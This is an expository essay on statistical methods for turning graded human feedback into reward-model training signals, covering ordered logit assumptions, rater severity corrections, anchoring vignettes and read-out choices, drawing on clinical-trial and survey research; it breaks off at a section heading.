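The researchers had planned to use an ordered logit. The Brant test gave p = 0.04, so they followed their backup plan and split the scale into two categories, with ventilation and death in the same one. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds ratio was 1.54, but the confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 3.66. The trial's monitoring committee had already recommended stopping the trial early because of the deaths.

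The sixfold odds ratio is based on only 13 deaths, so it is a weaker case for examining every threshold than it looks. By day 28 the count was 14 deaths against 6, and the difference was no longer significant. *Weathering the Storm*, a review, reports that the much larger RECOVERY trial, with 4,116 patients, found that tocilizumab improved survival. The sixfold odds ratio was therefore probably due at least partly to chance. The most serious outcomes are often the rarest, so estimates at the most important threshold can be the least reliable.

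### What it costs to cut a scale in two

Cutting a scale in two avoids the equal-effects assumption, since there is only one threshold left, but it throws away information. A standard approximation for small effects shows how much. If p₁ to p_K are the shares of the K grades, the information that each outcome carries about a common effect is proportional to

1 − (p₁³ + p₂³ + … + p_K³).

For five equally common grades, this is 0.96. Merging them into a group of two and a group of three reduces it to 0.72, so a study would need a third more people than with all five grades. Separating only the top grade from the rest reduces it to 0.48, so the study would need twice as many people as with all five.

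Published figures vary just as widely. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* (2022) reports that Armstrong and Sloan found the variance of the estimate was 25% to 50% higher after cutting the scale in two. In a study of 148 patients with seven outcome levels, Harrell estimated that cutting the levels into two groups would require 1.8 times as many patients with the best cut and 10.6 times as many with the worst. *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale* reports that using the whole Rankin scale in SCAST, a large trial of lowering blood pressure after a stroke, was equivalent to more than doubling the sample.

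These savings depend on the effects being roughly equal at every threshold. Uddin and colleagues give a hypothetical trial with three outcomes: death, survival on a ventilator and survival without one. If the treatment has an odds ratio of 1.5 at both thresholds, the ordered logit needs 764 patients and a comparison of deaths alone needs 2,526. If the treatment mostly prevents deaths, reducing them from 10% to 2.5%, the ordered logit needs 767 patients and the comparison of deaths alone needs only 326.

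A developer who reduces five grades to "good" and "bad" faces the same trade-off and must also decide which grades count as good. If grades of 3 and above count, A does better, with 90% good grades to B's 65%. If only 4 and 5 count, B does better, with 55% to A's 40%.

### Is the common odds ratio still useful?

*Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal* (Harrell, 2020) argues that the common odds ratio remains a sensible summary even when effects are unequal. Its main argument connects this ratio to the two-group Wilcoxon test, which many researchers trust. The test ranks all outcomes together and checks whether one group tends to have higher ranks. Its result is equivalent to the concordance probability c, the chance that a random member of one group does better than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half.

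The ordered logit is connected to the Wilcoxon statistic through its gradient. When two groups have the same score, each outcome adds to the gradient for its group's score the share of all outcomes below it minus the share above it. This difference is the outcome's rank, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so summing it over one group gives the Wilcoxon statistic.

Harrell also found a formula that converts one measure into the other:

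c ≈ OR^0.65 / (1 + OR^0.65), where OR is the common odds ratio.

*Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model* (Harrell, 2022) compares the two methods on 8,400 simulated trials, many of which severely violate the assumption that effects are equal at every threshold. The average error in the concordance probability c, as estimated from the proportional odds model, was about 0.004, and the two methods never disagreed about which group did better.

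One of his real examples concerns nausea after cancer treatment, rated on a six-level scale. The drug cisplatin multiplied the odds of exceeding each of the first four thresholds by 2.7 to 3.5, but the odds of the most severe nausea by only 1.4. The common odds ratio was 2.5, which converts to a concordance probability of 0.646, compared with the exact value of 0.647.

For A and B, the formula converts B's lead of 0.3 into a concordance probability of 0.55, close to the exact value of 0.54. B's lead therefore means only that a random grade for B is higher than a random grade for A slightly more often than it is lower.

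Harrell also quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, who imagines two colleagues cutting a three-point scale in different places. Senn argues that anyone who would accept either cut can hardly object to a compromise between them. This is persuasive when both cuts favour the same treatment. But with A and B, the two colleagues would recommend different responses, and the compromise would hide their disagreement about which failures matter.

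A common odds ratio can hide a drug's effect on a particular outcome. In the tocilizumab trial, the Wilcoxon calculation and Harrell's formula imply a common odds ratio of about 0.95, which suggests a tiny advantage for the drug, although 11 patients died on it and only 2 without it. Harrell accepts that the overall effect and the effect on deaths can point in opposite directions, and recommends a more flexible model for estimating effects on particular outcomes.

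Uddin and colleagues measured how often the common odds ratio is a poor guide to particular outcomes. In 38 comparisons from their 16 trials, it differed by more than 25% from the odds ratio for survival in 55% of cases, and from the odds ratio for leaving hospital alive in 24%. Some of these differences are due to chance, as Harrell's simulated trials would suggest, since half the comparisons had 323 patients or fewer. But chance doesn't easily explain why the common odds ratio was, on average, lower than the odds ratio for survival. Uddin and colleagues suggest that large differences were more frequent for survival partly because the ordered logit gives more weight to categories with more patients, and few patients die.

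Changing the summary does not solve the problem. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) favours generalised odds, which do not require equal effects. One version divides the chance that B beats A by the chance that A beats B, which gives 1.23. Long and colleagues object that such measures have the same drawback, since no single number can faithfully represent an effect that differs across the scale. *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) prefers a weighted average of the log odds ratios, which at least makes the weights visible. The average favours A with equal weights, but B with enough weight on the upper thresholds.

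Harrell's argument is strongest when a researcher wants to know whether a treatment generally helps. Uddin and colleagues' objection matters more for a reward model, because policy training uses the model's scores to trade one kind of improvement against another.

### Partial proportional-odds models

Peterson and Harrell proposed a more flexible model in 1990. Their partial proportional-odds model lets chosen features have different effects at different thresholds. For one such feature x, it can be written as

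log-odds of a grade above k = s − θ_k + γ_k x.

The score s includes the effect of x at the first threshold, and γ_k is the additional effect at threshold k, so γ₁ = 0. The data determine every γ_k in the unconstrained version, while the analyst fixes their pattern in advance in the constrained version. For example, the effect might change by an equal amount from each threshold to the next, or differ only at the top threshold.

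A constrained model would suit A and B. A straight line that starts at 3.0 and falls by 1.7 per threshold comes within 0.3 of all four differences in the first table. This pattern is typical of two responses whose grades differ in spread, and the earlier ordered logit with wider noise for B also fitted well. Tutz and Berger (2020), in *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable*, argue for this kind of compromise because they consider the ordered logit often too simple and separate effects at every threshold usually unnecessary. Their location-shift models give each feature one effect on the level of the outcome and another on its spread.

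*Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials* (Selman, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the options in 162 simulated scenarios with 3, 7 or 11 grades and at least 1,500 patients. The ordered logit was the most accurate when effects were equal or nearly so. When only the top threshold had a different effect, and both the effect and the number of grades were large, the ordered logit's 95% intervals for that threshold almost never contained the true value. The unconstrained model avoided this error, but so did separate logistic regressions, which are simpler. The choice of model mattered less when there were few grades.

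When Selman and colleagues applied the flexible model to a COVID-19 trial in Australasia, it gave implausible odds ratios for outcomes that few or no patients had. The same problem can occur with reward data when annotators rarely give the lowest grade.

The model can also produce impossible probabilities. Suppose that the log-odds of a grade above 1 are 2 + 0.5x and those of a grade above 2 are 0.5 + 1.5x. The two lines cross at x = 1.5. At x = 2, the chance of a grade above 2 is 97% and the chance of a grade above 1 is 95%, so a grade of 2 has a probability of −2%. A neural network can avoid this by predicting, for each response, one log-odds and a positive gap between each threshold and the next. It can then match any distribution of grades, as a softmax model can, but it no longer produces a single score to use as the reward.

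### Utility-weighted outcomes

Medical researchers who need a single number for a decision can assign each outcome a utility, a number for how desirable it is, and compare averages. Utilities usually run from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health, but can be negative for states that people consider worse than death. Long and colleagues show that seven studies assigned different utilities to the levels of the Rankin scale. The values depend on the country, the patients and the method of asking. Long and colleagues accept this subjectivity because people value states of health differently, and they suggest either choosing well-informed utilities or comparing several sets. They treat utilities as a supplement to the analysis of the full scale.

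Three invented sets of utilities for the tocilizumab trial show how much the choice can matter:

| Utilities for levels 1 to 7 | Tocilizumab | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps from 1 to 0 | 0.656 | 0.661 |
| The same, but mechanical ventilation also counts as 0 | 0.638 | 0.633 |
| Equal steps from 1 to 0.6, then 0 for death | 0.747 | 0.821 |

The first two sets give almost a tie, and the third clearly favours standard care. As in regression on grades, the result depends on numbers that can't be estimated from the data, but here the researchers state the numbers they chose, and readers can substitute their own.

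### A feature that prevents only the worst grades

Consider a warning about dangerous drug combinations in answers to medical questions. Most readers hardly notice it, but some answers would be harmful without it. These invented figures show its effect on grades:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| With a warning | 2% | 18% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

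The warning raises the log-odds of a grade above 1 by 1.7 and those of a grade above 2 by 0.3, and has no effect at the two upper thresholds. An ordered logit fitted to equal numbers of answers with and without the warning estimates a single effect of 0.13. It predicts that the warning reduces the share of 1s from 6.4% to 5.6%, but the share actually falls from 10% to 2%. It also predicts more 5s, although their share doesn't change.

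A friendlier tone that raises the log-odds by 0.2 at every threshold would reduce the share of 1s only from 10% to 8.3% in responses without a warning. The ordered logit nevertheless gives tone a larger reward than the warning, 0.2 against 0.13, so a policy that could add only one of them would learn the friendlier tone. Collecting more grades would make both estimates more precise without changing their order.

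When one feature breaks the assumption, the estimates for the other features may still be accurate. Harrell simulated about 2,000 trials with a patient characteristic that tripled the odds at the three lower thresholds and cut them to a third at the three upper ones. The ordered logit still estimated the treatment's effect as −0.96 on average, and the true value was −1. But the characteristic was unrelated to the treatment in these trials, whereas the features of a response often occur together. If careful answers tend to be longer and more likely to contain a warning, an error in the estimated effect of warnings can also affect the reward for length.

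A developer can check for this problem on held-out grades by comparing the predicted and observed shares above each threshold, separately for answers with and without the feature. In this example, the lowest grade is less than half as common as predicted among answers with a warning, and more than one and a half times as common as predicted among those without. This gap is more informative than a p-value because it shows how many bad answers the single score fails to predict. A second output that predicts the chance of the lowest grade could close the gap, but the developer would have to decide how much that chance should count in the reward.

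## Raters who use the scale differently

The threshold models so far have used the same thresholds for every rater, but raters differ. One may give a 5 to any answer without an obvious mistake, while another saves the 5 for answers that could not be better. Rater severity is how far a rater's thresholds lie above the average rater's, or below them if the rater is lenient.

### How a strict rater imitates a poor response

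Suppose the average rater's thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, as in the earlier example. A lenient rater's thresholds are all 1 lower, and a severe rater's are all 1 higher. The ordered logit uses only the difference between each threshold and the score, so raising a rater's thresholds by 1 has the same effect on the grades as lowering the response's score by 1. The table shows the expected grades of two responses, X and Y.

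| Response | Lenient rater | Severe rater | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, with a score of 0 | 3.66 | 2.34 | 3.00 |
| Y, with a score of 1 | 4.22 | 3.00 | 3.61 |

Both raters tend to grade Y higher than X. But if the lenient rater grades only X and the severe rater grades only Y, X averages 3.66 and Y averages 3.00. An ordered logit with the average rater's thresholds then gives X a score of 1 and Y a score of 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of X against Y by 2.7, when it should divide them by 2.7. More grades from the same two raters would not help if each still graded only one of the two.

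Assigning responses to raters at random removes this bias, but pooling still distorts the scores a little because the raters' differences in severity act as extra noise. For example, if a form has two grades and an average threshold of 0, and the lenient and the severe rater each supply half the grades, a score of 1 looks like 0.80 and a score of 3 looks like 2.61.

Developers often do not assign responses to annotators at random. They may send coding prompts to programmers, who may grade more strictly than other annotators. This lowers the reward of every response to a coding prompt by a similar amount, which cancels in policy training but not when a developer filters data by a fixed standard. Differences in strictness harm the policy when they correlate with something that varies between responses to the same prompt. For example, a new group of annotators might start work just as a new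 version of the language model starts writing the responses. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because one person judges both responses.

### Severity, stretching and drift

Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. The next table compares a cautious rater, with thresholds at −4, −1, 1 and 4, and an emphatic one, with thresholds at −1, −0.25, 0.25 and 1.

| Score of the response | Cautious rater | Emphatic rater |
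|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.20 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 4.44 |

Neither rater is more severe than the other, so adding a constant to one rater's grades cannot reconcile them with the other's. When a developer averages their grades, the emphatic rater has more influence on which response scores higher.

Annotators can also become more or less severe over time. If the typical response improves from a score of 1 to a score of 2 while annotators raise their thresholds by 1, the grades stay the same, and a reward model trained on grades from both periods would treat the old and new responses as equally good. Range-frequency theory, which *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) mentions, gives psychologists a reason to expect such drift. It holds that how people rate a thing depends partly on the range of things they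 have been rating and on how common each kind is.

A single correction per rater misses drift, which is change over time in how a rater uses the scale. Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on*, a set of slides about well-being surveys, makes the same point about repeated interviews, where economists often subtract each person's own average. A developer can measure drift by including old responses in new batches and checking whether their grades fall.

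### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers face this problem when they compare countries. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, even though Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

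King and colleagues address this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. In one set, everyone lacks clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who is about to win, Jane thinks voting against the government is futile, and Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence. All respondents read the same descriptions, so systematic differences in their ratings reflect differences in how they use the scale.

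The simplest correction replaces each self-rating with its position among the respondent's own vignette ratings. Three vignettes give seven positions, from below Moses to above Alison, because a tie with a vignette counts as its own position. After this correction, the Mexican respondents had more say than the Chinese. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, who suffers in silence.

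A developer could use anchor responses in the same way, by having every annotator grade the same few responses. If an annotator gives a 4 to both a new response and a mediocre anchor, the new response is only level with the anchor. This correction uses only the order of the responses, so it cannot show how far apart two positions in that order are.

The method needs two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the same thresholds for the vignettes as for themselves. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. In surveys, making one assumption more plausible can make the other less so. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, on a study of patients' quality of life, explains that detailed descriptions help people read a vignette in the same way, but can make it harder to empathise with the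 person described. People may then use the scale differently for that person than for themselves.

Tests of these assumptions have given mixed results. *Specification and testing of hierarchical ordered response models with anchoring vignettes* (Greene, Harris and colleagues, 2020) lists studies for and against each. Peracchi and Rossetti (2013) tested the two together on health questions from a European survey and rejected them. *Slipping anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) rejected both for older people in England, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for questions about memory and thinking. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* reports that both assumptions failed between eight countries in Africa and Asia, while vignette equivalence held within only some of them.

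Response consistency should be easier to satisfy in reward modelling, because the anchors and the new responses that annotators grade are the same kind of thing. It could still fail if annotators recognise the anchors and grade them more carefully. Vignette equivalence is the greater worry, since annotators may disagree about how good an anchor is.

### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues reduce this worry by asking about things on which people should agree. Some of their calibration questions ask how dark a circle is, on a scale from 0 to 100. They asked 3,358 online workers in the United States 18 calibration questions, including some vignettes, along with questions about well-being. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to rate their own well-being highly, and people who spread their answers widely on one set tended to do so on the other.

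After allowing for random error, each person's answers to the calibration questions were close to a linear transformation of everybody else's. Two numbers, a shifter (which corresponds to severity) and a stretcher, therefore describe how a person uses the scale. In a second survey, typically seven weeks later, about half of the variation in shifters and nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers had persisted. If annotators behave similarly, a developer would need to update estimates of their severity more often than estimates of their stretchers.

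General habits, common to all kinds of questions, accounted for about three fifths of the differences in scale use, so questions about circles can correct only part of the problem. The correction made answers more accurate where the researchers could check them. For example, it brought people's ratings of their own height on the 0-to-100 scale closer to their height in ordinary units.

How much the correction matters depends on what the ratings are used for. Benjamin and colleagues found that it hardly changed estimates of how life satisfaction varies with demographic traits, but it changed several results for anxiety. Correcting for both scale use and random error more than halved the estimated variance of well-being between people. Kaiser sees the modest effect on most regression coefficients as good news for happiness research, but asks whether it would hold across cultures. The same question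 applies to reward data, which often come from annotators in many countries.

Benjamin and colleagues also criticise the popular shortcut of subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by that person's standard deviation. This removes real differences along with differences in scale use. Suppose two equally strict annotators receive responses with average scores of −1 and 1. After the shortcut, both sets average zero, so the real difference of 2 is lost.

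### Threshold models with a term for each rater

A threshold model can estimate scale use and quality together. For rater j and a response with score s, one version is

P(grade k or lower) = σ(b_j θ_k + a_j − s).

The number a_j is the rater's severity, and the positive number b_j stretches the thresholds. Setting the averages of a_j and log b_j to zero fixes the origin and the unit. In a hierarchical version, the a_j come from a common distribution whose spread the model also estimates. The estimated severity of a rater who has given few grades is then close to the average, while with many grades the estimate mostly reflects those grades.

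King and colleagues use a related model, in which thresholds depend on traits such as country and age. Greene and colleagues apply it to 3,802 Europeans who rated their own pain and that of people in vignettes. Without the vignettes, the model could not show whether men gave lower ratings because they felt less pain or because they had a higher threshold for calling something painful. An ordinary ordered probit estimated the effect of being male at −0.16, and the model with a vignette estimated it at −0.24. However, traits alone are a poor guide to scale use, because Benjamin and colleagues found that differences within demographic groups were large compared with those between groups. A reward model should therefore use individual rater identifiers where possible.

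The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters' work overlaps, unlike in the example of X and Y. A reward model gets some overlap from the text, because two raters may grade different responses with similar features. That overlap is missing if one group of raters grades all the responses with a certain feature and no others, as when new annotators grade only a new model's output.

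#### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testers have long used a related model for examiners who mark essays. The many-facet Rasch model adds up the contributions of the response, the question and the rater:

log [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = s − d_i − a_j − τ_k,

where d_i is the difficulty of question i, a_j is the severity of rater j and τ_k is the threshold between grades k − 1 and k. It is an adjacent-category model. Its structure implies that two raters differ by the same amount on every response and every question. Psychometricians in the Rasch tradition do not add terms whenever the data contradict this. They treat a poor fit as evidence of a problem with a question, a rater or the quality being measured.

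### Language models as raters of hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this model to study nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The language models rated social-media comments, not AI output. The comments came from a collection of 50,070 that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for mass killing.

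The researchers first built a scale from the language models' ratings of 5,990 comments, without using human ratings. The resulting comment scores had a rank correlation of 0.916 with those from the human scale. The two scales agreed less well on spacing, which rank correlation does not measure. The questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further from the milder questions than they did on the human scale, which means the language models needed stronger evidence before agreeing with them.

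Sachdeva and Boudol compared the severity of language models and people using 70 comments that had more than 200 human ratings each. They fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings. A higher category means more hateful, so a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine language models were less severe than the median person. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B had −1.27, so their odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.2 and 3.6 times those of a rater with a severity of zero. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

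The language models agreed closely with one another even on questions where their thresholds were out of order. An adjacent-category model doesn't require thresholds to rise. Suppose a question has three answers, with thresholds at 1 and then −1. At a score of 0, the probabilities are 42%, 16% and 42%, and the middle answer isn't the most likely one at any score. Sachdeva and Boudol found out-of-order thresholds in the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. On violence, the language models still agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

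Raters can therefore agree closely without using all the grades as intended. Disorder can also occur when raters understand the grades, since most comments may either call for violence or not, which leaves little use for the answers in between. Merging the rarely used answers is a reasonable remedy in both cases, and the researchers who built the collection had already done this for the human ratings.

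A single severity value per rater was also too simple. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, GPT-OSS 120B became severe enough to nearly halve its odds of choosing an answer indicating more hate. Severity also varied with the target of a comment. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their general severity would predict, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. A developer who corrects an AI judge with a single number would leave such biases in the reward.

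### Separate corrections for 1,394 people

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for severity and stretching after training the reward model. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The main data set, PRISM, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries who scored responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 people with enough scores, Raj fits a line:

score = g_j · r + c_j + noise,

where r is the reward from a model trained on everyone's comparisons, the slope g_j measures stretching and the offset c_j measures leniency. A line fitted to a few scores is unreliable, so the method moves each estimate towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

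ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. On PRISM, the offsets have a variance of about 116 and the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5. For someone with 6 scores, V is 23.5²/6 = 92 and ω is 0.56, so an apparent leniency of 20 points becomes about 11. With 24 scores, ω rises to 0.83.

| Correction | Typical error on held-out scores |
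|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the root mean squared error, measured in points, by 8.58% compared with one line for everyone. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.46%, so severity matters much more than stretching here. The reduction was 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later scores from earlier ones, and 5.88% on conversations left entirely out of the fit. A rival method that groups people by learned prototypes reduced the error by 8.13% on the conversation test. The common line worked better for people with about three scores, and the correction became useful at five.

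#### Why pair accuracy cannot improve

Raj proves that benchmarks of pairwise ranking, such as RewardBench, cannot register the correction. If g_j is positive, then

g_j · r₁ + c_j > g_j · r₂ + c_j exactly when r₁ > r₂,

because one can subtract c_j from both sides and divide by g_j. Only one of the 1,394 people had a negative slope after shrinkage, and pair accuracy was 68.34% both with and without the personal corrections.

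The Bradley–Terry loss can change because it depends on the size of the gap between the two scores. It fell by 5.7%, and most of the improvement came from a minority of people. The slopes must be responsible, since an offset cancels when one person's two scores are subtracted. Raj instead links the improvement to people with unusual offsets.

In policy training, an offset again makes no difference, and a slope acts like a change in β. In Raj's policy-training test, the run with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence from the reference policy reached 1. The run with the corrected reward did not collapse, and a judge scored it 2.16 higher. This is encouraging, but a change in the reward's unit alone might produce the same result. A third run, with the uncorrected reward rescaled to the same spread as the corrected one, would test this.

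Raj also relabelled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new policies on them. This raised held-out pair accuracy by 8.8 points for one language model and 12.9 for another. If one person's correction applied to both responses in a pair, the uncorrected reward would have labelled nearly all of these pairs the same way, so the gain may come from relabelling, not from the correction.

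#### Where the correction failed

The method did badly in some tests on HelpSteer2. That data set does not identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five graded qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained on coherence, the correction cut the error for coherence by 42% when the underlying language model was Phi-3, but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. In both failures, the reward model gave nearly the same score to every response, and a slope is hard to estimate from scores that barely vary. These results are a reason not to apply the method to a weak reward model, but they provide little evidence about differences between people.

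The result on MultiPref, a data set of preferences on a five-point scale, is more relevant to grades. A formula that predicted the gain to within 0.2 percentage points on four other data sets predicted 18% on MultiPref, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the gap to the assumption that variation is normally distributed, which does not hold for five ordered answers.

### What a threshold version would change

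Raj's method treats scores as numbers. This is practical with 101 possible scores, since a threshold model would need 100 thresholds. With five grades, it causes errors because expected grades can't rise above 5. Suppose a very lenient rater's thresholds are all 2 lower than those of the average rater in the first example. As a response's score rises from 0 to 2, the average rater's expected grade rises from 3.00 to 4.22, and the lenient rater's rises from 4.22 to 4.84. A linear correction would treat the lenient rater as stretching the scale about half as much, although the two differ only in severity, which a threshold model would need one number to describe.

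If a developer added such a model after training the reward model, pair accuracy would stay the same, because each rater's expected grade rises with the shared score. Fitting the raters' thresholds and the reward model together would help more. The network would no longer have to fit a strict rater's low grades from the features of the responses, so the order of the rewards could change. In the example of X and Y, a few responses graded by both raters would be enough to reveal the difference in severity and put Y ahead.

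### When raters disagree about values

How harshly raters grade and how widely they spread their grades don't affect which of two responses they consider better. If one rater consistently grades a cautious refusal above a frank answer and another does the opposite, shifting or stretching their grades can't reconcile them. They disagree about what a good response is, and a developer who treats this as a grading habit and removes it is choosing between their views without saying so.

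The opposite inference is less safe, because a difference in values can look like severity. An annotator who thinks that a chatbot should not give medical advice may give every medical answer a 1 or a 2. On that topic alone, this person looks like a strict rater, and a correction for strictness would raise the grades. Grades on other topics can help distinguish the two explanations. If the same person grades recipes and code like everybody else, the low grades reflect a view about medical advice. The same check works for response B, which 25 of 100 people graded 1. If those 25 people grade everything low, B is less divisive than it looks, but if they grade other responses normally, they object to something about B itself.

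Slopes are also ambiguous, because in PEBS a person with a small slope may use a narrow part of the scale or may care little about the qualities that the shared reward measures. Raj concludes that the slopes on PRISM mostly reflect differences in values, because they vary far more than noise in the ratings would explain. This variation shows that the raters really differ, but stable grading habits would produce it too.

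Shrinkage adds a risk for unusual raters because it moves the estimates for people with few scores furthest towards the average. If those people come mostly from underrepresented groups, it weakens those groups' views most. On PRISM, the correction improved predictions for 72% of people and worsened them for 28%. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when rare views matter for a decision.

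A developer can limit the damage by choosing anchors whose grades depend little on raters' values, such as explanations of arithmetic with a known number of errors. Like the circles in the well-being survey, these anchors measure general grading habits rather than judgements about contested topics. The correction will be incomplete because some scale use is specific to a topic, but the developer is less likely to mistake a minority's objection for measurement error.

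## From predicted grades to a training reward

A model trained on grades can predict how likely each grade is, but policy training needs one number for each response. A read-out is the rule that turns the prediction into that number. Developers who start from the same predictions can train different policies if they use different read-outs.

### Three meanings of calibration

Developers like to know whether a reward model is "calibrated" before they rely on its numbers. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, point out that research on RLHF uses the word in several senses. With graded feedback it can refer to three different claims:

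| Claim | Data that can test it | What a monotone correction after training can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted grade probabilities match observed frequencies | Held-out grades | General over- or underconfidence, but not errors that cancel out |
| Reward gaps predict how often people prefer a response | Held-out comparisons | Gaps that are all too large or too small by the same factor |
| Reward gaps measure differences in value | Choices between trade-offs, or later outcomes | Wrong spacing, if the order is right and other evidence supplies the spacing |

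Thies and colleagues distinguish weak from strong calibration of grade probabilities. A model is weakly calibrated if, among all responses to which it gives a 30% chance of a certain grade, 30% get that grade, and likewise for every other percentage and grade. Strong calibration further requires that, among all responses with the same full set of predicted probabilities, the grades occur in those proportions.

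Weak calibration is not enough for a reward. Suppose a policy can answer in three styles, which are equally common in the data, and people grade the answers 1, 2 or 3:

| Style | Predicted shares of 1, 2, 3 | Observed shares | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 30%, 30%, 40% | 40%, 20%, 40% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Detailed | 30%, 20%, 50% | 20%, 20%, 60% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Chatty | 20%, 30%, 50% | 20%, 40%, 40% | 2.3 | 2.2 |

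The model is weakly calibrated. For example, it predicts a 30% chance of a grade of 1 for each brief or detailed answer, and 30% of these answers taken together get a 1. But it ranks chatty answers first, while people prefer detailed ones. Recalibrating each probability separately would change nothing, and a monotone correction of the reward would keep the wrong order. The developer would find the mistake only by checking each style separately.

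Even perfect grade probabilities do not determine which response people prefer. If one random person grades response A from the earlier example and another grades B, B gets the higher grade 47% of the time and A 39%. But someone who compares the responses judges both, and the table of two hundred grades does not show how the same person would grade A and B. The same frequencies could arise if 65% of people would grade B higher, or if 52% would grade A higher, so only comparisons can show which response more people prefer.

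Comparisons also show whether reward gaps are the right size. If every gap is twice as large as it should be, halving every reward corrects them. Peng and colleagues also allowed for a shift when they fitted a logistic curve to WildReward's gaps. More flexible curves can improve the predicted probabilities further, but they may not correspond to any rewards. Suppose 73% of people prefer X to Y, 73% prefer Y to Z and 80% prefer X to Z. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two percentages imply gaps of 1 each, so the gap between X and Z must be 2, which predicts 88%. A curve could map a gap of 2 to 80%, but policy training needs a reward for each response, and no three rewards fit all three percentages under that model.

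Thies and colleagues found that calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with accuracy in RLHF reward models. Neither calibration nor accuracy shows that the gaps between a model's scores measure differences in value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against interpreting the raw score of a model trained on comparisons as an absolute utility.

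### Four read-outs

The simplest read-out for a threshold model is its latent score. Three other read-outs use the predicted grades instead. They give each grade k a value v_k and take the average value as the reward:

v₁ + Σ (v_{k+1} − v_k) · P(grade above k), summed over k = 1 to 4.

Using the expected grade as the reward sets every step v_{k+1} − v_k to 1. An ordered logit doesn't use the grade numbers in training, and its thresholds can be unequally spaced, but computing the expected grade from its predictions still values every step equally. WildReward uses the expected grade as its reward. Using the probability of reaching a chosen grade, such as 3 or better, sets the step up to that grade to 1 and all other steps to 0.

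The developer can also ask people for the values. Suppose a grade of 1 is worth 0 and a grade of 5 is worth 1. If people are indifferent between a guaranteed 3 and a gamble with an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 1, then a 3 is worth 0.8. The table uses invented values of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1 for the five grades, which suit people who mainly want to avoid bad responses.

| Read-out | Response A | Response B | Higher reward |
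|---|---|---|---|
| Latent score (ordered logit, with A set to 0) | 0 | 0.3 | B |
| Expected grade | 3.35 | 3.35 | Tie |
| Probability of 3 or better | 0.90 | 0.65 | A |
| Probability of 4 or better | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |
| Elicited values | 0.82 | 0.67 | A |

Every row except the first uses the exact observed frequencies, so better predictions would not remove the disagreement. Elicited values are the only read-out here based on evidence about how much people care about each step. But each value applies to a whole grade, so if the lowest grade covers both useless and dangerous responses, people have to guess which kind they are being asked about.

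Another option is to draw a grade independently from each response's distribution and prefer the response that more often gets the higher grade, which is B. These preferences can form a cycle, which no set of rewards can reproduce. Suppose response U always gets a 3, V gets a 2 with probability 0.55 and otherwise a 5, and W gets a 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise a 4. Then U beats V 55% of the time, V beats W 67% of the time and W beats U 60% of the time.

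A fixed reference response removes the circles. The reward is then the chance of beating the reference, with ties counted as half. This is also an average of grade values, where each grade's value is the share of the reference's grades below it plus half the share equal to it. With A as the reference, the five grades have values 0.01, 0.06, 0.35, 0.765 and 0.965, and B's reward is 0.54, compared with 0.50 for A. The spacing of these values reflects how common the grades are for A, not how much people value each grade. The step from 3 to 4 is about eight times the step from 1 to 2 because A gets many 3s and 4s and few 1s.

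### The ends of the scale

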